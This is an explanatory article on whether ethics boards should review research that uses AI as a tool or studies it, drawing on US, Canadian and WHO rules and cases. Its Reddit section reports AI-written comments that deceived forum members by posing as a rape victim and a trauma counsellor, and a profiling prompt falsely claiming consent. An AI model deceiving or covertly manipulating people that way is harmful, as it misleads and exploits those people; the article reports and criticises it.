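# Should research ethics boards review studies that use AI as a research instrument?

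## What research ethics boards review, and by what criteria

A research ethics board is a committee that must approve research with human participants before it starts. In the US it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and in the UK, the EU and World Health Organization (WHO) documents, a research ethics committee. It is meant to protect the people whom researchers question, observe, treat or otherwise study. Most countries now have some system of this kind.

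Researchers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) lists AI tools that help to form hypotheses, design studies, find participants, monitor them remotely and produce scientific output. Social scientists use AI to transcribe interviews and sort the answers into themes. In many of these studies, researchers use AI to answer a question about something else, such as nurses, voters or a disease, as they might use a tape recorder or a statistics package. People disagree about whether a board should examine that use, and much of the disagreement concerns rules written without such tools in mind.

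The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), traces it to 1991 and to the principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement by a US national commission. The rule changed little until a 2017 revision, which researchers have had to follow since January 2019. Canada's counterpart is the Tri-Council Policy Statement, whose current edition is TCPS 2 (2022). The Panel on Research Ethics, which Canada's three federal research agencies set up in 2001, develops and interprets it.

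### The board and its powers

The Common Rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one no tie to the institution. Members may not review studies in which they have a conflicting interest. A board that lacks some expertise may invite a specialist, who cannot vote. For example, a board of physicians and a lawyer could consult a data security specialist.

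The board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. It can suspend or end its approval if the researcher doesn't follow its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may block an approved study, but they may not authorize a study without the board's approval. Canadian boards have much the same powers. For example, the terms of reference at Ontario Tech University, which cite TCPS 2, allow the board to approve, reject, propose modifications to, or terminate research.

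Boards review studies before they begin. Federally supported US research that needs approval cannot start until the institution certifies that the board has approved it, and in Canada even a pilot study must wait for the board's approval. Some oversight continues afterwards. A US researcher must get approval before changing a study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard, and the board must review again, at least once a year, any study that needed a full meeting. The yearly review normally stops once only data analysis remains, even if the data still identify people.

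### The two tests

A study comes before a board only if it is research and only if it involves human participants.

Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital is doing research if it counts falls to learn why elderly patients fall, but not if it counts them on one ward to decide where to put handrails. The rule excludes journalism, biography, oral history and similar work that focuses on the individuals it describes. It also excludes public health surveillance, criminal investigation and certain national security activities.

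The Canadian definition of research is wider than the US one. *TCPS 2 (2022)*, from the Panel on Research Ethics, defines research as an undertaking meant to extend knowledge through disciplined inquiry or systematic investigation. It does not require the knowledge to generalise, and its chapter on scope does not exclude journalism or oral history. An oral history of a single mining village could well be research in Canada but not in the US. The Canadian policy does exclude quality assurance, programme evaluation, staff performance review and artistic practice, unless they are done to answer a research question.

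The US test for participants, whom the rule calls human subjects, has two branches. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either

- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples.

The first branch applies even if nobody could recognise the person. Somebody who fills in an anonymous questionnaire for a researcher is still a human subject, because interaction includes any communication between the two. The second branch covers research with no contact, such as a study of medical records, if the information is private and identifiable. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that it would not become public, and identifiable if the investigator knows or can readily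 find out whose it is. The latest revision added the word "generates". As SACHRP, the advisory committee to the US health secretary, explained in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), a combination of datasets can identify people when no single dataset does.

In Canada, whether someone counts as a research participant depends on their role in the study. Participants are people whose data, biological materials, or responses to a researcher's questions or interventions bear on the answer to the research question. A hospital clerk who supplies staffing figures as part of the job is not a participant, but becomes one if asked for a personal opinion of the hospital. Canadian boards also review research on tissue from the dead, while a US human subject must be alive. Canada also defines identifiable information more broadly, as anything that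 may reasonably be expected to identify someone "when used alone or combined with other available information", while the US definition concerns whether the investigator can readily ascertain the person's identity.

### Exemptions and levels of review

Both countries free some studies that meet the two tests. The Panel's stated reason is that the people concerned have protection by other means.

Canadian researchers need no review if they rely entirely on material that the law both makes public and protects, such as court judgments or public archives, or on material in the public domain where the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Material from an online group with restricted membership does not qualify. The US exemption for reusing existing data is simpler and applies whenever the identifiable information is publicly available.

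Observation in public places is exempt in Canada if the researcher stages nothing and speaks to nobody, if the people observed do not expect privacy there, and if the published results identify no one. In the US it shares an exemption with surveys, interviews and educational tests. Any of three conditions is enough for that exemption:

- the researcher records the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is;
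- disclosure outside the study would not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation;
- the information does identify people, but a board carries out a limited review of how the researcher will protect privacy and confidentiality.

The two countries differ most on data without identifiers. In the United States, the Common Rule does not apply to a researcher who receives a file of patient records without identifiers. It does cover a researcher who reads identified records and copies out only facts without identifiers, but exempts the work if the researcher neither contacts the patients nor tries to re-identify them. In Canada, according to the Secretariat on Responsible Conduct of Research, "anonymous" information is information that never had identifiers, such as the answers to an anonymous survey. Only that kind is exempt,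 and only if linking, recording or publishing it does not make anyone identifiable. A file from which someone has removed the names still goes to the board. In *REB Review*, a set of official answers to questions about the policy, the Panel asks boards to check whether the new use respects the original consent, where its terms are available, and whether linkage could expose anyone. In November 2024 the Secretariat held a session on the difficulties this distinction may cause, *Reflecting on the TCPS definitions of "anonymous" and "anonymized"* (2024).

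The World Health Organization (WHO) lists the Declaration of Helsinki and the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) among the major international guidance documents, and both call for review by an independent committee. The WHO considers it consistent with international guidelines to exempt studies that analyse public data or observe public behaviour, provided that anything that could identify individuals or groups is anonymised or coded. It adds that many exempt studies still raise ethical concerns.

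A study that is not exempt gets either full or expedited review. Full review takes place at a meeting with a majority of the board present, including a nonscientific member, and approval needs a majority of those attending. The chair or one or more experienced members can conduct expedited review for minor changes to approved research and for studies that appear on a published federal list and carry no more than minimal risk, which means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Expedited reviewers can approve a study or ask for changes, but only full review can end in refusal. The limited privacy check on some exempt studies can also be expedited.

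Canada has the same two levels and calls the lighter one delegated review. It defines minimal risk slightly differently, by comparing a study's risks with those in the parts of participants' own everyday lives that relate to the research. The level of review depends on the risk, and the Panel on Research Ethics has confirmed that having few participants does not by itself qualify a study for delegated review.

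### The approval criteria

To approve a study under ordinary review, a US board must find that the study meets every applicable criterion in section 46.111 of the Common Rule.

Risks to participants must be as low as the study allows. Researchers must use procedures that are consistent with sound research design and don't expose participants to unnecessary risk. Where possible, they should use procedures that participants are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment. The requirement of sound design gives boards some basis for reviewing methods, and Canadian boards likewise review the ethical implications of a study's methods and design.

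The risks that remain must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. A board counts only the risks and benefits that the research itself adds. A cancer patient in a study of hospital food faces the risks of chemotherapy with or without the study, so the board does not count those risks. The rule also expressly excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the findings.

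The selection of participants must be equitable. The board considers the purpose and setting of the research and takes particular care over people who are open to pressure, such as children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making. A separate provision requires the study to include added safeguards when such people are likely to take part.

Two of the criteria require researchers to seek consent and to document it. Researchers must give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, in language they understand. That includes the purpose of the research, the procedures, the foreseeable risks, how far records will be kept confidential, and the freedom to refuse or leave without penalty. If the study collects identifiable information, researchers must also say whether they might remove the identifiers and reuse the data in other studies. A board may waive consent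 if the risk is minimal, the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver.

The last two criteria apply "when appropriate". The plan must provide for monitoring the data to keep participants safe, which matters mostly in trials of treatments, and it must protect privacy and confidentiality. The rule leaves the definition of adequate protection to guidance from the health secretary and, in practice, to the board's judgment.

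### Official guidance on AI

Neither the Common Rule's definitions and criteria nor the TCPS 2 chapter on scope mentions AI tools. In a 2022 paper, SACHRP observed that research with AI and large datasets was relying on exemptions that "were not developed for this purpose", so a study could comply with the rule and still protect people inadequately. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of identifiable information at least every four years, and the committee called that re-examination overdue. But SACHRP only advises, and its paper deals chiefly with building AI systems out of people's data. The paper offers little help to a board evaluating a transcription program.

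No official US guidance on that narrower question appears to have followed. The Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office responsible for the rule, held a workshop, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), partly to consider what might inform future policy. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed AI among the open questions for policymakers, but it again focused on data used to develop AI applications, along with AI's growing ability to re-identify people. The National Institutes of Health issued reminders about AI in June 2026, but according to the University of Maine's *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI* (2026), they concern research integrity.

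The position in Canada is much the same. In June 2026, the newest guidance on the Panel on Research Ethics' home page was about research during public emergencies, and the Panel's *TCPS Interpretations* had categories for consent, privacy and scope but none for AI. The federal funders' *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence in the development and review* is about grant proposals. WHO's 2026 report does treat research with AI tools as a separate category, but it covers only health research and offers its advice as a starting point. Boards must therefore work from the general rules.

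### Forty interviews, without AI

Suppose a university researcher with a federal grant wants to know why nurses leave hospital work. She interviews forty nurses who plan to resign, records the conversations, types them up herself, marks the recurring themes and publishes an article that quotes the nurses under invented names.

The study counts as research in both countries because it is systematic and she hopes to learn something about nurses in general. If she were recording these forty nurses' life stories for their own sake, it might not count as research in the US. The study also involves human participants in both countries. In the US, it is enough that she obtains information about living people by talking to them, whether or not they can be identified, though her recordings and contact list do make the information identifiable. In Canada, the nurses are participants because their answers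 bear directly on her research question.

In the US, interviews with adults can be exempt under any of the three conditions. Her recordings identify the nurses, so she cannot use the first. The second is doubtful, since a nurse who criticises an employer on tape could suffer for it at work. That leaves the third, under which a single reviewer checks only whether she has adequate arrangements for privacy and confidentiality, including where the recordings are stored, who can hear them and when she will erase them. Federal regulations do not require the study to meet the other criteria, including consent. If she took notes without names and made no recording, she might need no board review at all. If the forty interviewees were schoolchildren, the interview exemption would not be available, and the board would have to apply all the criteria.

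Canada has no exemption for interviews, so the study goes to the board. The risk is probably minimal if she protects the nurses' identities well, so one or more delegated reviewers can handle it. They consider risks, benefits and consent together, and the consent form must indicate who will have access to information that identifies the nurses.

That last item can bring her back to the board. Suppose the form promised that only she and one assistant would hear the recordings, and halfway through she decides to send them to an outside typing service. The Panel on Research Ethics considers whether a change departs from what participants agreed to. Because the form specified who would have access, she must submit an amendment and work out with the board whether to tell the nurses. In the American version of the study, the same decision would change the privacy arrangements, the only part of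 her plan that a reviewer had examined.

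## AI as the instrument of a study and AI as its object

Suppose the researcher in the nursing study uses one AI program to transcribe her forty recordings and another to sort the nurses' answers into themes. She still wants to know why nurses leave hospital work, so AI is an instrument of her study, like her recorder. If she asked instead whether the transcription program handles strong accents as accurately as a typist, AI would be the object of her study.

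In general, AI is the object of a study if the research question is about how an AI system performs or what effects it has. It is an instrument if it does part of the work in a study of something else. One test is to imagine a person doing the AI's work. If the researcher could still answer her question, perhaps more slowly, the AI is an instrument. A typist could replace the transcription program in the study of nurses, but not in the study of the program itself.

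An AI program can be both the instrument and the object of a study. If a researcher studying nurses checks a transcription program against a typist on five recordings and later publishes its error rate, she has also studied the program.

### The WHO report and its three categories

The World Health Organization published its report on AI-related health research in September 2026, after member states, ethics committees and researchers asked for one. A working group drawn from WHO's expert group on AI ethics, its ethics review committee and outside specialists developed the text. The report is mainly for ethics committees and researchers, but also for health ministries, funders, regulators, journals and companies. It has no legal force. WHO (2026) announced it as a set of recommendations, but the text contains only "considerations", which WHO expects countries to apply in different ways.

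WHO describes one way for committees to choose which AI-related studies to review, but declines to prescribe a method. The one it describes resembles the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk. A committee would class each study as unacceptable, high, limited or no risk, and would scrutinise only the two upper classes. But WHO adds that a study in the lower classes can still produce wrong results that spread through a field, so it may need a quick check too. A committee that accepted this point would have some reason to look at almost every study.

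The WHO report divides AI-related health research into three categories. The first is research with data that uses AI, such as training a model to recognise breast cancer in mammograms that hospitals have already collected. The second is research with AI tools, where AI is the instrument. The third is research on AI tools, where AI is the object, as in a study of 25 adolescents in psychiatric treatment that explored whether software could detect depression from their voices. WHO holds that ethics committees should review health research that tests AI tools on human participants, but says only that AI instruments "may require scrutiny" by a committee or some other body.

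The data category overlaps with the other two. In the mammogram example, AI is the object because the researchers compare the model's accuracy with that of physicians. Other researchers in that category might use machine learning only as an instrument, to run a more sophisticated regression on an existing dataset, and WHO thinks that such a use may need no ethics review.

### Sorting the uses by contact with participants

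WHO lists eight ways in which health researchers already use AI tools:

- to form hypotheses and design studies;
- to identify and recruit participants;
- to collect data from participants, for example through a chatbot;
- to obtain consent, again through a chatbot;
- to generate synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones;
- to produce materials for a study to test, such as public health messages;
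- to estimate whether a proposed treatment or programme would improve on what people get now;
- to select and analyse results, which can include deciding what data to leave out, and to produce text and figures.

The list omits transcribing and coding interviews, and it groups very different activities together. A nurse in the interview study would notice if AI asked the questions, but not if it had suggested the hypothesis. It helps to sort the uses by how much contact the AI has with participants.

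AI can summarise earlier research on why nurses resign, or write the code for the researcher's charts, without receiving any information about the forty nurses. But if she pastes ten rows of her data into a coding assistant to find an error, the assistant receives information about ten nurses.

Participants' contact with AI is indirect when it handles their data but never interacts with them, as when it transcribes, codes or analyses interviews. Nurses interviewed for a study, for example, may never learn that a program processed everything they said.

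Contact is direct if AI recruits people, seeks their consent or interviews them. Recruitment often starts with indirect contact, before anyone has agreed to anything. WHO describes software that searches for people who may have a condition such as tuberculosis without knowing it. The software creates new and sensitive information about them, which some may not want to know. It can also miss people whose characteristics were rare in the data its developers used. WHO suggests that a committee ask researchers to document how they looked for such bias, since the committee may be unable to detect it itself.

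### A chatbot that asks for consent

On consent, WHO relies on one study. *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023) describes a US project that looks for the genetic causes of undiagnosed conditions in families. Between June and December 2022, each family could go through consent with a staff member or online with a chatbot. Seventy-four families started with staff and 54 with the chatbot.

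The median chatbot conversation took 44 minutes, including any breaks, compared with 76 minutes for a conversation with staff. The median time from referral to consent was 5 days with the chatbot and 16 with staff. More than a third of chatbot users finished outside weekday working hours. Because no staff member could judge whether they had understood, users took a ten-question quiz on topics such as whether taking part was voluntary and whether it carried risks. About 96% of the 59 people who took the quiz passed within two attempts, and staff followed up with the two who failed.

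Families chose whether to use the chatbot or speak to staff, so those who picked the chatbot may have been more ready to decide quickly. Most of those who enrolled were white. Families who spoke to staff took no quiz, so we can't tell which group understood more. Several of the authors worked for Invitae, the genetic testing company behind the chatbot.

The chatbot also had little in common with current AI systems. It followed a fixed script, which the hospital's review board read and approved in advance, and users picked from prepared replies. Savage and colleagues chose a script because a generative chatbot, which composes its own replies, might give people false information. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a generative chatbot could obtain valid consent. WHO worries that a chatbot could reduce consent to clicking through an agreement and may not suit children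 and vulnerable people. It considers chatbots more promising for low-risk studies that already take consent electronically.

In this project the chatbot was an instrument of the genetics study and the object of the paper about consent. Families were going to rely on the chatbot's script to decide whether to join the study, so the board would have had the same reason to read it even if nobody had written the paper.

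### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to measure how well AI could change people's minds. AI was the object of the study, because the researchers could not have answered that question with comments written by people.

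The forum's members did not know that they were in a study or that AI had written the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, posted by 33 accounts and later released by the forum's moderators. In 43% of them, the supposed author claimed a personal, professional or social identity. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, according to the moderators' statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

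The researchers also used AI as an instrument. For some comments, a separate model read a member's past posts and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the comment could appeal to that person. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quoted the instructions to this model, which included the false claim that the members had given informed consent. This profiling drew some of the most serious complaints against the study, and a board that examined only the persuasive AI would have missed it.

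A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One of the project's four studies was to use chatbots in online forums. The project reached the committee in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

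The researchers told participants nothing and broke the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Unlike the US and Canadian boards, which can refuse a study, the Zurich committee could only make recommendations. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment afterwards.

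The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. At first the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments start.

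In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said she would have checked whether the Reddit study posed no more risk than daily life, whether there was another way to answer its question, and whether the answer was worth the lack of consent. She would also have checked whether the researchers would tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils.

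All of these questions would apply if graduate students had written the comments under false names. The only difference AI made was that a committee could not know in advance what the comments would contain. Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist, and she thought this would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk class.

A comparable study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), went much more smoothly. Its AI systems argued people into false beliefs, but participants had consented, knew they were talking to AI and received corrections before they left. The committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology deemed the work exempt. In both studies, AI was the object and tried to change people's minds, but the researchers treated participants very differently.

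### An AI interviewer

Now suppose the nursing researcher lets an AI system interview the nurses. It reads each answer and composes the next question, and the nurses can talk to it through a link whenever they like. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists this convenience as an advantage of the method, but warns that such a system may ask shallow questions, misunderstand answers or omit important details from its summaries.

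The nurses are still human participants. US rules count an online questionnaire as interaction even though no researcher is present, and an interview by AI is hard to distinguish from that. The US exemption for interviews does not specify who must ask the questions, so it probably still applies, and a single reviewer would check only the privacy arrangements. That reviewer should learn that the recordings go to the company that runs the AI, but need not ask whether the nurses know they are talking to a machine, or what happens if one of them breaks down while describing a patient's death. Canadian reviewers would consider both, as part of consent and risk.

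Whether the AI is the instrument or the object of a study makes little difference to the person answering its questions. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared five AI interviewers by having them question 450 people on the topics of three published studies, which covered obesity and weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and AI in office work. The AI interviewers were the object of the study, but participants in the obesity interviews still faced questions about obesity and weight, as they would have in a study of obesity. If such questions can upset people, they can do so in either kind of study.

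Studies differ in how they disclose the use of AI to participants, and boards can examine that disclosure whatever the research question. In *AInterviewer* (2026), which the University of Copenhagen's review board approved, researchers randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer and told them which they had. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers mentioned the AI interviewer during recruitment, and a human researcher opened and closed each session. The experiment in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) depended on temporarily withholding the AI's role. Participants led an interview while a researcher added questions written by AI, and they learned where those questions came from only after judging them.

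At least one ethics committee, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, has explicitly reviewed and approved a study's use of AI. The study, *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), examined public participation in urban planning. People in it conversed with language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. The researchers repeatedly told participants that they would be dealing with AI, asked them not to enter names, and kept their demographic details separate from their answers.

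### The AI Scientist and its reviewers

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers, carries out machine learning research from start to finish. It proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. Its experiments are done entirely on computers. One of its manuscripts was about detecting crop pests, and no ethics board would have had a reason to review that work.

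In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested whether such manuscripts could pass peer review. They picked three and submitted them to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers assessed 43 papers in all. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew all three, as agreed beforehand.

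The reviewers in this experiment were human participants because the team was studying their judgments. The University of British Columbia's Behavioural Research Ethics Board approved the study. Under the approved plan, reviewers knew that a few submissions came from AI, but not which ones, and could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had also agreed to the experiment. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the team's earlier report, mentions the same ethics board approval.

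The AI Scientist was thus the instrument of the pest study and the object of the peer review experiment. The board got involved only because people would read the results without knowing who or what had produced them. If the team had only put the manuscripts on its own website, it probably would not have needed approval.

Like the Reddit experiment, this one showed people AI-written text without telling them which text it was, to see how they judged it. But the workshop's reviewers were warned and could opt out, and the organisers, whose position was much like that of Reddit's moderators, gave permission first.

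### Whether the distinction settles anything

The two tests for review, whether a project is research and whether it involves human participants, do not depend on the role of AI. For example, AI was the object of both projects involving the Reddit comments. The researchers who posted the comments were experimenting on people, whereas Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed only the public, machine-written text, which did not identify anyone, and treated their work as exempt from review.

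People's contact with AI calls for board review only if it is part of research. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the organisers of a large AI conference provided AI-written reviews of submitted papers to thousands of authors and reviewers. The organisers also surveyed people about the reviews and received 5,834 responses. Boards at three universities reviewed the survey's design. A conference can offer AI reviews as a service without involving a board, but it needs a board's attention once it collects people's answers to learn something general from them.

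A board should still ask different questions depending on whether AI is the instrument or the object of a study. If AI is the object, the board has to judge whether the question about AI is worth the risk to participants. WHO also wants participants in such studies to learn in general terms how the system works and, where relevant, how often it makes mistakes. A family that joins a genetics study through a chatbot has less need for an explanation of chatbots, but it does need to know that it is talking to one and how to reach a person.

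The distinction also affects what boards learn about a study. A researcher who studies an AI interviewer has to describe it in her application, because it is her topic. A researcher who uses the same interviewer to study nurses might write only that she will conduct interviews online, so the board might approve the study without knowing about the AI. A board can avoid this by asking every applicant whether AI will interact with participants or receive their data.

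WHO suggests that treating AI tools as exceptional may stop being helpful as AI becomes ordinary in health research, and that general research ethics guidance could absorb the advice about them. It also observes that such tools have no agreed definitions and that many developers may offer marketing in place of evidence. If nearly every study uses AI, a rule requiring boards to review every such study would cover nearly all research, including work with no participants. A board could still pick out the studies in which AI talks to participants or handles what they have said.

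## Studies that use AI but involve no human participants

Suppose the researcher studying nurses does not interview anyone. She could have an AI system summarise everything published on why nurses resign, or analyse hospital staff records that no longer carry names. She could also have it invent realistic staff records, or answer her questions in the role of a nurse. In the US, a board would usually have no authority over studies like these, because they have no participants and the data identify no one. The question is whether using AI is a good enough reason to send them to a board.

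### Literature reviews

The rules are clearest for a literature review. In the US, the University of Washington's *Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025), a worksheet for deciding whether a project needs review, treats publicly available data as not private, so the Common Rule does not cover a researcher who only reads them. According to Canada's Panel on Research Ethics, that country's exemption for public material includes print and electronic publications, and can apply even to those that name people. Under both sets of rules, it makes no difference whether the researcher or an AI system reads the articles. NC State University (2025) tells its researchers that its board "does not regulate many aspects" of research that uses AI, though many such studies still need approval.

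A project that starts as a literature review can come to need ethics review. If the researcher asks other researchers for interview transcripts from their earlier studies and gives them to the AI, she is using unpublished information about people, and the ordinary tests apply. They also apply if the AI combines published sources and identifies an unnamed nurse in a case report. Both countries' rules could then require review, because the researcher would be generating identifiable information about the nurse.

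The more common danger is that the AI will invent a source or misreport a finding. A hospital that relied on the literature review could then adopt a useless policy, but the study has no participants for a board to protect, and the researcher and the journal's reviewers are best placed to catch the error.

### Records without identifiers

Whether studies of de-identified records need review depends on the country. In the US, the Common Rule does not cover records that researchers receive without identifiers. It may not cover coded records either, in which a number replaces each name. The University of Washington treats coded records as non-identifiable if, for example, the holder has destroyed the key linking numbers to names or has agreed never to give it to the research team.

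Several European countries are similarly permissive. According to the World Health Organization, Switzerland and the European Union do not require ethics review of research on anonymised data. They also exempt the reuse of data if people gave broad consent to future research and a committee approved it beforehand. The UK does not require ethics approval for research on anonymised health data that researchers obtain under an agreement.

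By contrast, the Indian Council of Medical Research, which sets India's standards for medical research, requires ethics review for using health datasets, reusing medical records and collecting data that may serve health research. Canada is closer to India than to the US. It generally requires review for the reuse of anonymized records, according to the Secretariat on Responsible Conduct of Research, even if nobody has kept a code linking the records to people and the remaining details carry little risk of identifying anyone.

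The Indian and Canadian requirements apply whether or not a study uses AI. A researcher in Delhi who counts diagnoses in a spreadsheet needs review, as does one who trains a model on the same records. An American researcher with a de-identified file needs no review under the federal rule, whichever method she uses.

The University of Washington's *For the Record* (2025), a newsletter for researchers, announced that some AI research on de-identified data would need board review from September 2025. The policy applies when a School of Medicine researcher leads a study that uses AI and de-identified data from the university's medical system, and those data would be sensitive if re-identified, as health, financial or personnel records would be. The university's reason was that AI systems may identify people in datasets previously thought to be de-identified. Its *Human Subjects Research Determination*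 worksheet lists only one change since September 2025, to its formatting in February 2026.

Researchers do not need review if the data stay inside a secure environment run by the medical system, or if an "honest broker", an intermediary certified by the medical system, finds that the risk of re-identification is low.

Suppose a psychiatrist at the university wants to sort 5,000 de-identified clinic notes by theme. She needs no review if she reads them herself or has an AI system on the hospital's secure servers sort them. If she uploads them to an outside AI company, she has to go to the board unless an honest broker has cleared the notes. So the policy does not treat AI as a sufficient reason for review, and much depends on where the data go. The university lets researchers decide for themselves whether a study needs review, so the policy also relies on her to notice that hers meets the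 criteria.

### Synthetic data

An AI model generates synthetic data after learning the patterns in real records. A model trained on the records of 10,000 patients might learn how age, diabetes and kidney disease are related, and then generate 10,000 records of fictitious patients, with roughly the same relationships. Some datasets combine synthetic and real data. Researchers hope to share such data without revealing anyone's private information, and to add records for groups that are scarce in existing datasets.

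Research that uses only fully synthetic records appears to fall outside the Common Rule, because such records are not about living individuals. Some American medical researchers already classify it that way, because the records contain no real patient's health information. They see the lighter oversight as an advantage because it lets them get results sooner.

But someone first has to train the model on real records. If researchers train it on records that identify patients, they are using identifiable private information, and the ordinary tests apply to that step. In Canada, training on anonymized records would generally need review too. It is less clear how Canadian boards should treat a later study that starts from the finished synthetic file. The synthetic records never contained identifiers, which is how Canada defines anonymous information, but they derive from records that did.

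WHO gives three warnings about synthetic data that bear on review.

People may still be identifiable from synthetic data. The risk is higher when the data are only partly synthetic, and it may be impossible to make synthetic voices or video fully anonymous. This is an ordinary privacy risk, and a board that considered the original records could consider it too.

WHO also warns of "intersectional hallucinations", combinations of traits that appear in the synthetic data but not in the real data. For instance, a synthetic file might contain a cluster of young widowed men with a rare heart condition when the real file had no such patients. Some of these combinations are unavoidable, because a model that reproduced every relationship in the original exactly would have copied it, and the privacy benefit would be gone. Synthetic data become more useful but less private as they get closer to the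 real data.

Medical research that uses synthetic data can have serious consequences for patients. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, argue that heavy use of synthetic data in medical AI can spread bias and produce unwarranted confidence in the resulting models. WHO quotes their concern that models may underestimate the risks faced by clinically vulnerable groups if the synthetic records lose the relationships between variables. However, any patients harmed by such a model would be future patients, and the Common Rule tells boards not to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A US board could ask whether the study's design was sound, but it would have little basis for refusing the study to protect patients whom the model might affect years later.

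WHO is also concerned that researchers or companies could use synthetic data to avoid oversight. A company that is not allowed to share its patients' records could generate a synthetic version and share that. WHO says researchers should use synthetic data to strengthen privacy, not to escape scrutiny, and asks them to document where the data came from and what biases and privacy risks they carry. These requests are reasonable, but a board that has decided synthetic data are outside its remit will never see the documents. It would be easier to review the project that creates the synthetic data, while the real records are still involved, than every later study that uses the data.

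### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is an AI system that answers a survey as though it were a particular kind of person. A researcher might tell a language model that it is a 45-year-old intensive care nurse with two children, ask it why it wants to resign, and repeat this with a thousand different descriptions.

Neither the Common Rule nor the Canadian chapter on scope mentions this method, but their definitions seem to settle whether it needs review. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual, and these studies have none. The University of Washington's worksheet says an opinion normally counts as information about the person who holds it, but nobody holds the opinions that the model produces. The Canadian definition of a participant also covers only people. No review is necessary, however many questions the researcher asks the model.

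If a researcher who uses a model to simulate nurses also surveys fifty real nurses to check its answers, those nurses are participants and the board reviews that part in the usual way. She might also base each simulated nurse on a real one, by giving the model a transcript of an interview with that nurse and asking it to predict what the nurse would say about pay or a manager. The transcripts would be information about living people. If she could tell whose they were, the predictions could count as identifiable information she had generated about those nurses, even though they never gave those answers. A board could reasonably ask whether the nurses had agreed to have such predictions made.

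Without such links, the main risk is that the answers are wrong. A model could give a stereotyped picture of what immigrant nurses think, and newspapers could report it as survey results. This could harm immigrant nurses even though none of them took part in the study.

### Can studies without participants still do harm?

Because of risks like these, proponents of extending review argue that boards should examine studies the rules don't cover, since such studies can still harm people and no other body examines them beforehand.

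Such studies can do harm. WHO describes a researcher in New Zealand who obtained chest X-rays from a public health service, removed the identifiers and made the images available to researchers worldwide. A later project combined them with other datasets and showed that individual X-rays could be linked, so anyone who held identified X-rays of the same patients could have identified the patients in the shared images. The researcher's team received a request to take the images down and stop sharing the data. WHO does not report that anyone identified a patient, so the case is evidence only of a risk.

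Some data are harder to protect than others. WHO notes that it may be impossible to de-identify a voice or a genome completely, since a genome can be traced through relatives whose sequences are known. According to the Canadian policy, a few details may be enough to identify someone who lives in a small place, has an unusual occupation or has a very rare disease. AI makes re-identification easier because it can search and combine sources that nobody would have had time to compare by hand.

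A study can also harm a group without identifying any of its members. WHO's examples include genetic variants and brain-imaging markers of addiction, which insurers could use to charge members of a group more or refuse to cover them. WHO also cites research in which AI inferred people's sexual orientation from images of their faces more accurately than human judges did. A government or employer that adopted the method could harm people whose pictures were never in the study.

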